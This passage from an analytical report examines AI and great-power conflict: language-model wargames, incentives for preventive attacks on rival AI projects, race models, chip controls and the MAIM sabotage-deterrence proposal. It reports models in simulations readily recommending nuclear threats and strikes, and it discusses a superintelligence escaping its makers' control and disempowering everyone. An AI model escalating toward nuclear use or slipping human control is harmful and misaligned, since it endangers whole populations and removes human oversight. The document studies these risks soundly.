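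By contrast, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games. Part of the difference comes from the length of the games. The two players made about 31 choices between them in an average game, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each choice would add up to almost 50 per cent over the game. The rest could come from the rules, the models or the pressure of facing an opponent.

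Jensen and colleagues also added text saying that the situation endangered the country's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. This made three of the eight models choose nuclear threats or nuclear use 4 to 8 percentage points more often. The researchers added the two statements together, so they cannot tell which one had the effect. The country the model was advising mattered more. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

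The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

These results extend those of Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024). In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, all five earlier models they tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

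### What the simulations cannot show

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between language models provide evidence about the models rather than about people. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy concerns threats and resolve, while private discussions of doubt and restraint seldom become public. A model trained on that writing may therefore recommend standing firm more often than a real government would. A model also has no family, city or career to lose, and no war between nuclear powers has been large enough for researchers to check its choices against those of real governments.

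A model may also repeat history instead of responding to its situation. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, League and Dawson found that France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

The simulations are more relevant to the advice leaders might receive. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already help advise human strategists. A model that readily suggests threats could influence a crisis even if a person makes every decision. None of these studies measured whether leaders would follow such advice.

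League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times while changing only its goals and the way it chooses its moves. That could show whether the rules cause the escalation.

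## Why rival AI projects may see each other as existential threats

Governments could also threaten each other over AI. A government that expects a rival's AI to overturn the balance of power has a motive to attack the project, much as Israel had a motive to bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria.

Companies build the most advanced AI systems, but governments control the armed forces that might defend or attack them. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney treats the United States and China as single decision-makers. He thinks this is fairly accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. He keeps the simplification partly because the American government would probably take a more active role if China attacked.

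Foreign governments may see little difference between an American company and the American state, and some executives encourage this view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official who read that could reasonably conclude that Meta's data centres were part of a national effort.

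### The argument for attacking

Some Americans want the United States to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, because they think the first country to have it will dominate the others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that assumption for the sake of argument. They argue that if it is true and rival governments know it, those governments have good reason to attack before the American project succeeds. A similar fear underlies Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's (2025) proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

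The argument for attacking has four premises:

1. Leaders believe that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large and lasting enough to impose its will on all rivals.
2. They expect the winner to use that advantage against them.
3. They think an attack would delay the rival enough to matter.
4. They fear losing the race more than they fear retaliation, including nuclear retaliation.

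Katzke and Futerman call such an attack pre-emptive, but in the usual terms it would be preventive.

Suppose leaders see a 50 per cent chance that a rival's project will bring a decisive advantage, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would then use it to end their country's independence. If they count that outcome as a loss of 100, doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. An attack that halved the danger would reduce this loss by 10, but it might also start a nuclear war, which they also count as a loss of 100. They attack if they put the chance of war at 5 per cent, because that adds an expected loss of only 5, but hold back if they put it at 15 per cent, which adds 15.

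They would also hold back if any one of the other figures were less than half as large, because the attack would then save them less than 5. Serious doubt about a single premise can therefore prevent an attack.

### Whether the first to finish could dominate

The argument that one country could gain a decisive advantage starts with AI that can do AI research. Each improvement would help its makers produce the next one faster, a process called an intelligence explosion. Delaney describes how a small lead could grow until the leading country could hinder its rivals' AI projects, outproduce them and build weapons they could not match. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 experts how fast technology might advance once AI outperformed people at most tasks. More than half saw at least an even chance that progress would become over ten times faster within five years.

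Katzke and Futerman argue that faster progress would not be enough without a sudden military leap, because rivals who watched the leap happen gradually could build their own systems or intervene. They focus on superintelligence rather than AGI, meaning AI that only matches people, because a country might have to spread AGI through its economy to benefit from it, which would give others time to keep up.

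Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but Katzke and Futerman point out that it is not willing to lose a major city to do so. The same fear would restrain a country with superintelligence unless it could destroy or block nearly every missile aimed at it.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Either would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions before relying on it. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon concludes that even a country with a vastly larger economy and stronger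 conventional forces could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Delaney considers one of the more speculative ways around this problem, which is to use swarms of tiny drones to block missile launchers with small explosions. He thinks dozens of warheads might survive, and that their owner would probably launch them.

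A lead might also be smaller or shorter than its holder hoped. Factories and armies take time to turn a brilliant design into working equipment, and spies may steal the technology. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that armies at war constantly adapt to each other, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win.

These are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, but the political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the case for attacking depends on what leaders believe. Leaders who fear that a rival will soon be able to disarm them may attack even if engineers could have told them this was impossible. In the early 1940s, few people outside the nuclear projects could have judged whether an atomic bomb would work, and a government considering an attack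 on an AI project might also have to rely on a small group of experts.

The contributors disagree about when such mistakes are most likely. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it leads competitors to neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, but governments in a close race have strong reasons to keep secrets.

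### What leaders say about winning

In remarks reported in September 2026, President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else. Two years earlier, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first. Rendall and colleagues cite both as evidence that many Americans believe a race is under way.

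Neither statement quite commits the United States to the first premise. Trump did not say what the winner would gain, and a president could say the same about a contest for markets and military contracts. The commission's proposal did concern AGI, but the commission is an advisory body and does not set policy. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought the dominant aim in American politics was still to keep a general lead in technology, which a government can pursue for decades without expecting anyone to win outright.

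The evidence about China is more mixed. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Delaney notes that more of China's influential figures than America's seem to doubt that the current approach of training ever larger language models will lead to superintelligence. If they keep that view and turn out to be wrong, an American success could take China by surprise, in which case its government would have had no reason to attack beforehand.

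However, a government can fear a technology it is not racing to build. China's restraint is better evidence of its own plans than of how its leaders would react if American companies seemed close to superintelligence. The risk of a preventive attack depends on what the side that is behind believes about the side that is ahead. American companies are generally ahead, so China's beliefs matter more here than Trump's.

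Public statements are also poor evidence of private fears. A president who wants companies to invest may exaggerate the prize. A government considering an attack has good reason to hide its fear. Leaders may not even have settled views, since according to CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), analysts have studied how AGI would affect US-China competition less rigorously than they have studied the technology itself.

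### Why the loser might expect the worst

A country that trusted its rival could let it win. But *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025), from the American research organization RAND, describes the United States and China as having extremely negative views of each other's intentions. Delaney adds that the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests, so Chinese leaders could expect it to do the same to them once they could no longer resist.

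Advocates of an American lead have said things that would add to this fear. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei meant to defend democracy, but the comparison is unlikely to reassure the Chinese and Russian governments.

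The winner could promise to leave others alone, but the commitment problem would be extreme, because a decisive advantage would remove most of the pressures that normally make governments keep their promises.

The winner might still decide that conquest was not worthwhile. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let a country get its way against any opponent, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so while losing almost nothing. To conquer a rival, a country with only a decisive advantage might have to divert resources from rapid growth at home, give up valuable trade and accept some risk to its cities. If the United States would lose more than it gained by subduing China, China would be safe even though it could not win. But Chinese leaders would have to trust that the United States saw conquest as a net loss, and would continue to see it that way as its power grew.

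Leaders could also fear a rival's superintelligence without thinking that the rival wished them harm. Its makers might lose control of it, and it could then disempower everyone. Even a sincere promise of restraint would not reassure leaders who feared such an accident. Rendall and colleagues count loss of control as a third risk of an AI race, besides losing the race and starting a war, and consider it the one that earlier arms races lacked. Katzke and Futerman argue that people who want to race cannot easily dismiss this risk, because a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be powerful enough to threaten the superpower that built it.

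### Whether an attack would gain enough time

An attacker could begin with cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and might go on to assassinate researchers or fire missiles at data centres. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. He thinks this is achievable because AI companies concentrate their computing power in a few large sites that are fairly easy to damage. Malicious code could also make the United States distrust its own AI, and China might create some of that distrust just by claiming to have planted such code. The most extreme attack he considers is a nuclear explosion high above the country, which could damage electronics across much of the United States and set AI back by years.

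*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a more sceptical essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The United States could also move its computing underground or spread it over many sites, although this would be slow and expensive.

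The disagreement resembles the one over raids on nuclear programmes. The 2025 strikes on Iran's scattered nuclear sites delayed its programme by about six months, which would only just meet Delaney's standard. An AI project's copied software and trained engineers would also be hard to destroy with bombs.

A six-month delay to the leader helps an attacker more if the attacker is close behind. If the leader is 12 months from superintelligence and the attacker is 18 months away, the delay lets the attacker catch up. If the attacker is 36 months away, it is still 18 months behind after the delay, and would have to keep attacking or use the time to negotiate. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. By this arithmetic, though, Russia would also gain less from a single attack.

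The speed of AI progress also complicates the argument for attacking. If progress is gradual, the attacker has time to act, but its rival is less likely to gain a decisive advantage. Very fast progress may give the rival that advantage before the attacker notices. The argument is strongest at speeds between these extremes, and Delaney thinks that progress over months or years would probably give China enough warning.

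### Weighing the race against nuclear war

An attacker would have to believe that its own nuclear weapons will soon stop protecting it, but that its rival won't retaliate with nuclear weapons. These beliefs are in tension, and Fearon's argument gives two reasons not to attack. If nuclear weapons will still deter a country with superintelligence, the country that loses the race can survive. And until someone builds superintelligence, attacking a nuclear power is as dangerous as ever.

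Katzke and Futerman answer that an attacker might expect the war to stay limited, because it could use cyber weapons or conventional missiles and both sides would want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The attacker might then prefer an uncertain risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They think having non-nuclear options might even make war more likely, because non-nuclear attacks seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

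In the model of preventive war, the decision to attack depends heavily on how costly the war would be. Suppose the prize is again worth 100. If a nuclear war would cost each side 50, the declining state would not fight even if its chance of winning were about to fall from 100% to zero. If the fighting would stay limited and cost each side 10, a fall of just over 20 percentage points would be enough to make it fight when no concession was possible. A government would therefore have reason to attack only if it expected its rival to become much more powerful and expected the rival's response to an attack to be fairly restrained.

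Delaney gives several reasons why China might not be so optimistic. Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war. The United States might publicly commit to severe retaliation. It might also see an attack on its AI facilities as more serious than China intended, because they also serve its economy and armed forces. Missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would break radically with normal conduct, whereas cyberattacks are already common. If the two countries were already at war over Taiwan, however, further attacks would seem less drastic.

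A government that still hopes to catch up with a rival's AI project has less reason to attack it. Katzke and Futerman think a country can race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what superintelligence would do, do not know about the project, or believe they can win. They doubt that anyone could hide a project of the necessary size. A close race would keep the rivals hopeful, but it would also leave neither side confident of winning, which people who favour racing want to avoid.

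### Racing towards a shared disaster

Fear of losing control of superintelligence might not slow the two sides down. Tan (2025) explains why in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In his model, two countries can each deploy an AGI that may be safe or may cause a disaster for everyone.

Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI to the country that deploys first, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the loss that each country would suffer in a disaster and *I* the cost of deployment. If the country that comes second gains nothing from a safe AGI, the two can expect

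first country: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

second country: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term is the same for both, so the advantage of going first is *πV* − *I*, regardless of the disaster's size.

Suppose *V* is 60, *π* is 0.5 and *I* is 10.

| What happens | Payoff if a disaster costs 100 | Payoff if a disaster costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The country deploys first | −30 | −80 |
| Its rival deploys first | −50 | −100 |
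| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Going first is better than coming second by 20 in both columns, although both countries would be better off if neither deployed. If a disaster causes a loss of 100, each country prefers to go first whenever *V* is above 20, but it can expect an overall gain only if *V* is above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a disaster widens the region by raising its upper limit to 220 and leaving the lower one unchanged.

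A country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 30 per cent chance, then deploying first lowers the risk of disaster, by its own estimate, from 70 to 50 per cent. The expected benefit of going first doubles if the disaster would be twice as bad. The people who worry most about an accident may therefore be among the most eager to win the race.

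Tan attributes his result to the shared disaster and the winner-takes-all prize, but it also depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If the country thinks its rival might wait too, a worse disaster does make it more cautious. With a disaster cost of 100, waiting brings an expected loss of 50 times the chance that the rival deploys, and deploying brings a loss of 30, so waiting is better if that chance is below 60 per cent. With a disaster cost of 200, waiting is better if the chance is below 80 per cent.

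Other models support this reading. Tan contrasts his own with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the two countries have not yet started racing and must choose whether to do so. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the danger of losing control outweighs the advantage of being first. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that a state is partly deterred from breaking an agreement if it expects to suffer from a catastrophe it might cause. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

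In Tan's model, countries can deploy or wait but cannot attack. Suppose one of them could stop its rival by force, after which neither would deploy. In the example, a country that is sure its rival will deploy should prefer attacking to deploying first if it would lose less than 30 from the attack. If the loss from a disaster is 200, that threshold rises to 80. Fear of disaster may therefore make an attack more attractive without slowing the race.

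Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the rivalry between the United States and China, starting with a prisoner's dilemma. In this simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The possibility of AI-made "wonder weapons" or of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse, while adding shared risks such as misuse or loss of control can make cooperation possible. The prisoner's dilemma assumes that sabotage benefits the attacker, but the payoffs would be different if the attacker expected heavy retaliation.

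### People playing the race

Researchers have also asked people to act out such a race in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI. Four teams typically play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time. Interruptions to the computer chip supply slowed the players' AI projects but did not stop them, and made the situation less stable.

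The players' companies often stressed safety when talking to governments and neglected it internally. If real companies did the same, a government might sincerely but wrongly assure its rivals that its AI projects were safe.

The game Intelligence Rising shows that people who accept the idea of a race can come to see force as an option. But the game starts from conditions that resemble a race, and its designers want to make players more aware of catastrophic risks. Players lose nothing if their imaginary country starts a war, so the game is a poor guide to how often real governments would choose force.

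In a set of RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) asked participants how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is a more direct clue about the role of beliefs, and it fits the first premise. However, the exercises did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who favour aggressive policies may also be quicker to believe that being first is decisive.

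RAND has since developed Breakwater, a game specifically about preventive attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) says the game is meant to show when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI progress affect the risks they take. RAND presents its lessons from early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. An earlier RAND game, Tsunami, covered the wider effects of AGI on relations between states.

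### How likely an attack is

Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the argument. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

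That figure is the chance that attacks or threats will hold back American AI. Leaving out the American response gives a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) of a damaging Chinese attack, which is the more relevant number here. This is Delaney's personal estimate and depends heavily on his definitions. A successful cyberattack would count, even if nobody died and no war followed. Delaney also acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it thought the United States would hit back hard.

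Burdette and Demelash examined the political pressures for preventive war in three scenarios and consider war unlikely in absolute terms. Sabotage could still be fairly likely, since most cyberattacks do not lead to war. On balance, the model of preventive war supports their conclusion. The shift in power might be very large and fast, which makes war more likely, but leaders would be unsure that it was coming, and a war between nuclear powers could be too destructive for any shift in power to justify.

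Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. This reverses the usual picture, in which the country losing the race attacks the leader. One likely reason is that a state with AGI could fight from a stronger position, would have less to fear from retaliation, and would be sure that the technology worked. Similarly, in the early 1960s the United States, which already had nuclear weapons, considered attacking China's nuclear programme. If Burdette and Demelash are right, China might have more reason to fear an American attack after the United States gets AGI first than the United States has to fear a Chinese attack before then.

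Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, infers from this work that if an attack is most likely when leaders believe in powerful AI, experts who convince them of its importance could make war more likely. Keeping leaders ignorant would also be dangerous, since they might learn the truth suddenly in the middle of a crisis.

In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller and his colleague David Frelinger suggest a way out of this dilemma. They argue that much of the instability comes from the belief that whoever crosses some AGI threshold first will inevitably dominate the world. Leaders can reject that belief and still take AI very seriously.

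## Coercion between AI rivals: chip controls and threats of sabotage

The United States and China each restrict the sale of things the other's AI industry needs, though neither has openly attacked the other's AI projects. In October 2022 the American government stopped exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and many of the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the controls as a way to slow China's progress while American companies pursued AGI.

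Denying a rival something is different from threatening the rival, because a threat is conditional. The United States did not offer to lift its 2022 chip controls if China changed some policy. In the compliance condition, *p* and *q* were about equal, because China would lose the chips whatever it did. The controls could slow China down without any decision by the Chinese government.

Since then the United States has loosened the controls in some ways and tightened them in others. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China one of its better models if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. Meanwhile, Chinese companies were renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use Nvidia's chips without importing them. In November 2026 a new American rule extended the controls to some of this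 rented computing power.

China first responded with a legal complaint but later began to withhold its own exports, including rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China refines most of the world's rare earths.

| When | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines | A complaint to the World Trade Organization two months later |
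| December 2024 | Wider controls on chipmaking machines and memory chips | A ban the next day on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony |
| April 2025 | Steep tariffs on Chinese goods | Licence requirements two days later for exports of seven rare earths |
| September 2025 | Export controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much wider rare-earth controls in October, covering some goods made abroad |

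All of this retaliation was economic. Chip controls do not explain all of it, because the tariffs of April 2025 had little to do with AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, accuses Beijing of using its hold over supply chains as a weapon. The United States uses its hold over chips in much the same way.

China's rare-earth controls were closer to coercion than the American chip controls, because Beijing could grant or refuse each licence and was willing to bargain over the rules. Trump answered the October controls by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff. After he met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended its September rule, each for a year. China's pressure apparently reversed the latest American measure. But the main chip controls stayed in place, and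 the two sides also traded concessions on tariffs and farm goods, so it is hard to tell how much the rare-earth controls achieved.

The United States and China each depend on the other for something they cannot quickly replace. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as dominant in critical raw materials and the wealthy democracies as dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Amanda Hsiao of the Eurasia Group describes the disputes of 2025 as "multiple rounds of chicken" that ended in a tactical truce because each government recognized how much the other could still hurt it (NCAFP, *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group*, 2026).

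Like the oil embargo on Japan, the chip controls cut off a vital supply. But China can keep using the chips it already has and make more, whereas Japan's oil was gone once it was burned. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has adapted some of its models to run on Huawei chips. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so the controls still slow China down. They would give China a motive to fight only if its leaders thought that falling behind would soon leave them helpless. So far, China has responded with its own trade restrictions.

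### The proposal to threaten sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more dangerous kind of pressure called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project behind it. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

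The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* gives two reasons for rivals to fear this. A country that started one might gain weapons nobody else could match, or might lose control of its AI, which would endanger even its allies.

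A state would escalate only if milder measures failed. It would first spy on the project, then secretly degrade its training runs, the long computations that produce new models. Next it could openly attack the data centres with cyber weapons, and finally with missiles, although Hendrycks and his co-authors thought missiles would probably be unnecessary.

Spying on AI companies has already begun. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that foreign groups, mainly in China, were extracting American AI models on an industrial scale, but that the copies did not match the originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). The thieves wanted to catch up with the American projects, not stop them, but a successful theft would also reduce the American lead.

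Hendrycks and his co-authors list several conditions for keeping MAIM stable. Governments should tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They should build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them so heavily that rivals would see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. They should also learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Eventually, inspections and devices that report where chips are could replace some spying.

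The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a country refrains from a nuclear attack because the victim would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's AI project before it was finished, without waiting to be attacked, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Sabotage can therefore serve as a punishment or as brute force. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the proposal, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to threaten sabotage first, giving the rival a chance to change course before any sabotage takes place.

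Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that MAIM could be read as either a forecast or a recommendation. A reply posted under their article defends it as both. It argues that states can already cripple each other's AI projects and have reasons to do so, and that they should preserve this vulnerability as the technology changes.

### What a rival would gain by complying

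In the RAND paper *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival wrecked the project. If so, *k*, the loss from punishment, is about equal to *d*, the loss from complying. Then (*p* − *q*)*k* cannot exceed *d*, even if sabotage is certain and the state fully trusts that it will be safe if it complies. The state may as well continue and hope the sabotage fails.

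A narrower demand could solve this problem. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to aim their threats at especially risky methods, above all recursion, so that a rival could keep the rest of its AI industry. Suppose a country would lose 20 units by giving up recursion, but 60 if it were sabotaged, because much of its economy relies on the same data centres. If the chance of sabotage is 0.7 after defiance and 0.1 after compliance, complying reduces the expected loss from sabotage by (0.7 − 0.1) × 60 = 36 units. This is more than the 20 it would give up, so the country should comply. If it instead had to give up all advanced AI and lost 60 units by doing so, it should refuse, because that loss would exceed 36.

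Pride could lead a country to refuse a demand it would otherwise accept. Wildeford and Delaney expect American politicians to portray a settlement made under threat of sabotage as giving in to blackmail. In the example, the country would refuse if the humiliation added more than 16 units to its loss from complying.

Complying would also be dangerous if the rival secretly continued its own recursion. Under MAIM, both countries' projects would stay exposed to sabotage, so each could enforce the bargain, but only if it could see what the other was doing.

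### Whether anyone could draw the line

AI usually improves in small steps, so a country can approach superintelligence without any single event as unmistakable as a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Suppose AI does 60 per cent of the research at an American company one year, 80 per cent the next and 95 per cent the year after. China could object at any of these points, but each step might look too small to justify an attack.

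Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help would clearly have crossed a line. They also deny that a line has to be precise. Laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word, and people still obey them. Governments could refine their demands through talks and use mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far. The researcher David Abecassis objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections it would take months or years, and that states could agree on earlier warning signs.

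Even a clear line would be of little use if nobody could see when a country crossed it. This is Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but they may miss an important advance that comes from a better algorithm. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and hardware than its American competitors, and senior American officials said it had surprised them. Research may also move too fast, or take place in too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Governments would have good reason to spread false information about their progress, and it would be hard to tell a spy checking for danger from one stealing the technology.

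Suppose a government watches 200 foreign AI projects, and ten of them are real attempts at recursion. Its spies flag nine of those ten, but they also flag a tenth of the 190 harmless projects, so 19 of their 28 alarms are false. If the government attacked after every alarm, most of its attacks would hit harmless projects, and it would still miss one real attempt.

Frequent false alarms also weaken the assurance. A country that complies may be sabotaged anyway because its rival mistakes an ordinary project for a recursion. If this raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.4 in the earlier example, complying avoids an expected loss of only 18. That is less than the 20 the country gives up by complying, so it should refuse.

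Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict but think this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that the threat of sabotage could persuade reluctant governments to accept inspections. But Iran, which they use as a comparison, suspended its cooperation with inspectors after the attacks of June 2025, and the IAEA lost track of much of its uranium. MAIM depends on each side knowing what the other is building, and sabotage could leave them unable to find out.

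### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government, which could rebuild its data centres or move the work to safer sites. Sulmeyer (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers struggle to predict the results. But people planned and ran most of those attacks, so capable AI systems might do better.

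Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are unusually easy targets. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large to put underground easily and that give off too much heat. Security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money and slow them down.

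They add that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. This is true if the aim is to make the project seem not worth pursuing. Suppose a government's project costs 30 units and success would be worth 100. The government will give up if it thinks the chance of sabotage stopping the project is above 70 per cent, whoever the saboteurs are. But anonymous sabotage is a poor way to make a demand, because the victim does not know whom to satisfy or what to stop, and may mistake the damage for an accident.

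A government could also protect the project instead of giving it up. If sabotage has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, the average gain is 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10. If fortifying the data centres costs another 20 units but halves that chance, the average gain rises to 0.7 × 100 − 50 = 20. A threat of sabotage can therefore lead a rival to build the hardened project that MAIM's proponents want to prevent.

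Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival which fortified its project and rejected talks would reveal its belligerent intentions. But that rival might be acting only out of fear. Even so, a competitor that saw the fortifications going up would know that sabotage would soon be harder, and so would have a preventive motive to attack before they were finished.

### Whether the threat would make war more likely

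Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state pursuing total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage would be self-defence. This moral argument cannot make an attack safer, because both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, and the victim's own idea of self-defence will influence how it retaliates.

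The victim may also be able to deter the sabotage. According to Wildeford and Delaney, American policy in 2018 did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China would risk nuclear war by sabotaging an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja cite a similar American warning as evidence that vague threats work, since no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. But that warning is meant to deter sabotage, and if it keeps China from attacking American power stations, it may also keep China from attacking American data centres.

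Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could resist MAIM by committing itself to massive retaliation, fortifying its projects and hiding how advanced they are. They call this risky, but not obviously worse than MAIM without close coordination. If China had also committed itself to attacking any recursion, neither side in this game of Chicken could back down.

Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. Under the strike condition, such a spiral seems unlikely to begin with missiles. Suppose a state would lose 60 by bombing a rival that would have left it alone, 70 if both sides attacked and 80 if it waited and the rival attacked. The first-strike advantage is only 10, because a rival that lost its data centres could still retaliate with missiles and cyberattacks. The state should wait unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60/70,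 or about 86 per cent.

Secret sabotage is more tempting. If the state would lose only 5 by quietly sabotaging a peaceful rival, the threshold falls to 5/15, or 33 per cent. Fear could therefore set off a round of covert attacks long before either side was ready to use missiles. The danger of war would then depend on whether the victims discovered the sabotage and how they responded.

In their 2025 paper *Against Racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum count nuclear instability among the dangers of the race itself, and think carefully designed deterrence might be better than racing. Hendrycks and Khoja also blame the race for the danger. They expect that without agreed rules, states would attack earlier and with less warning, and that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war. They think MAIM gives states smaller steps to take first and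 a reason to talk.

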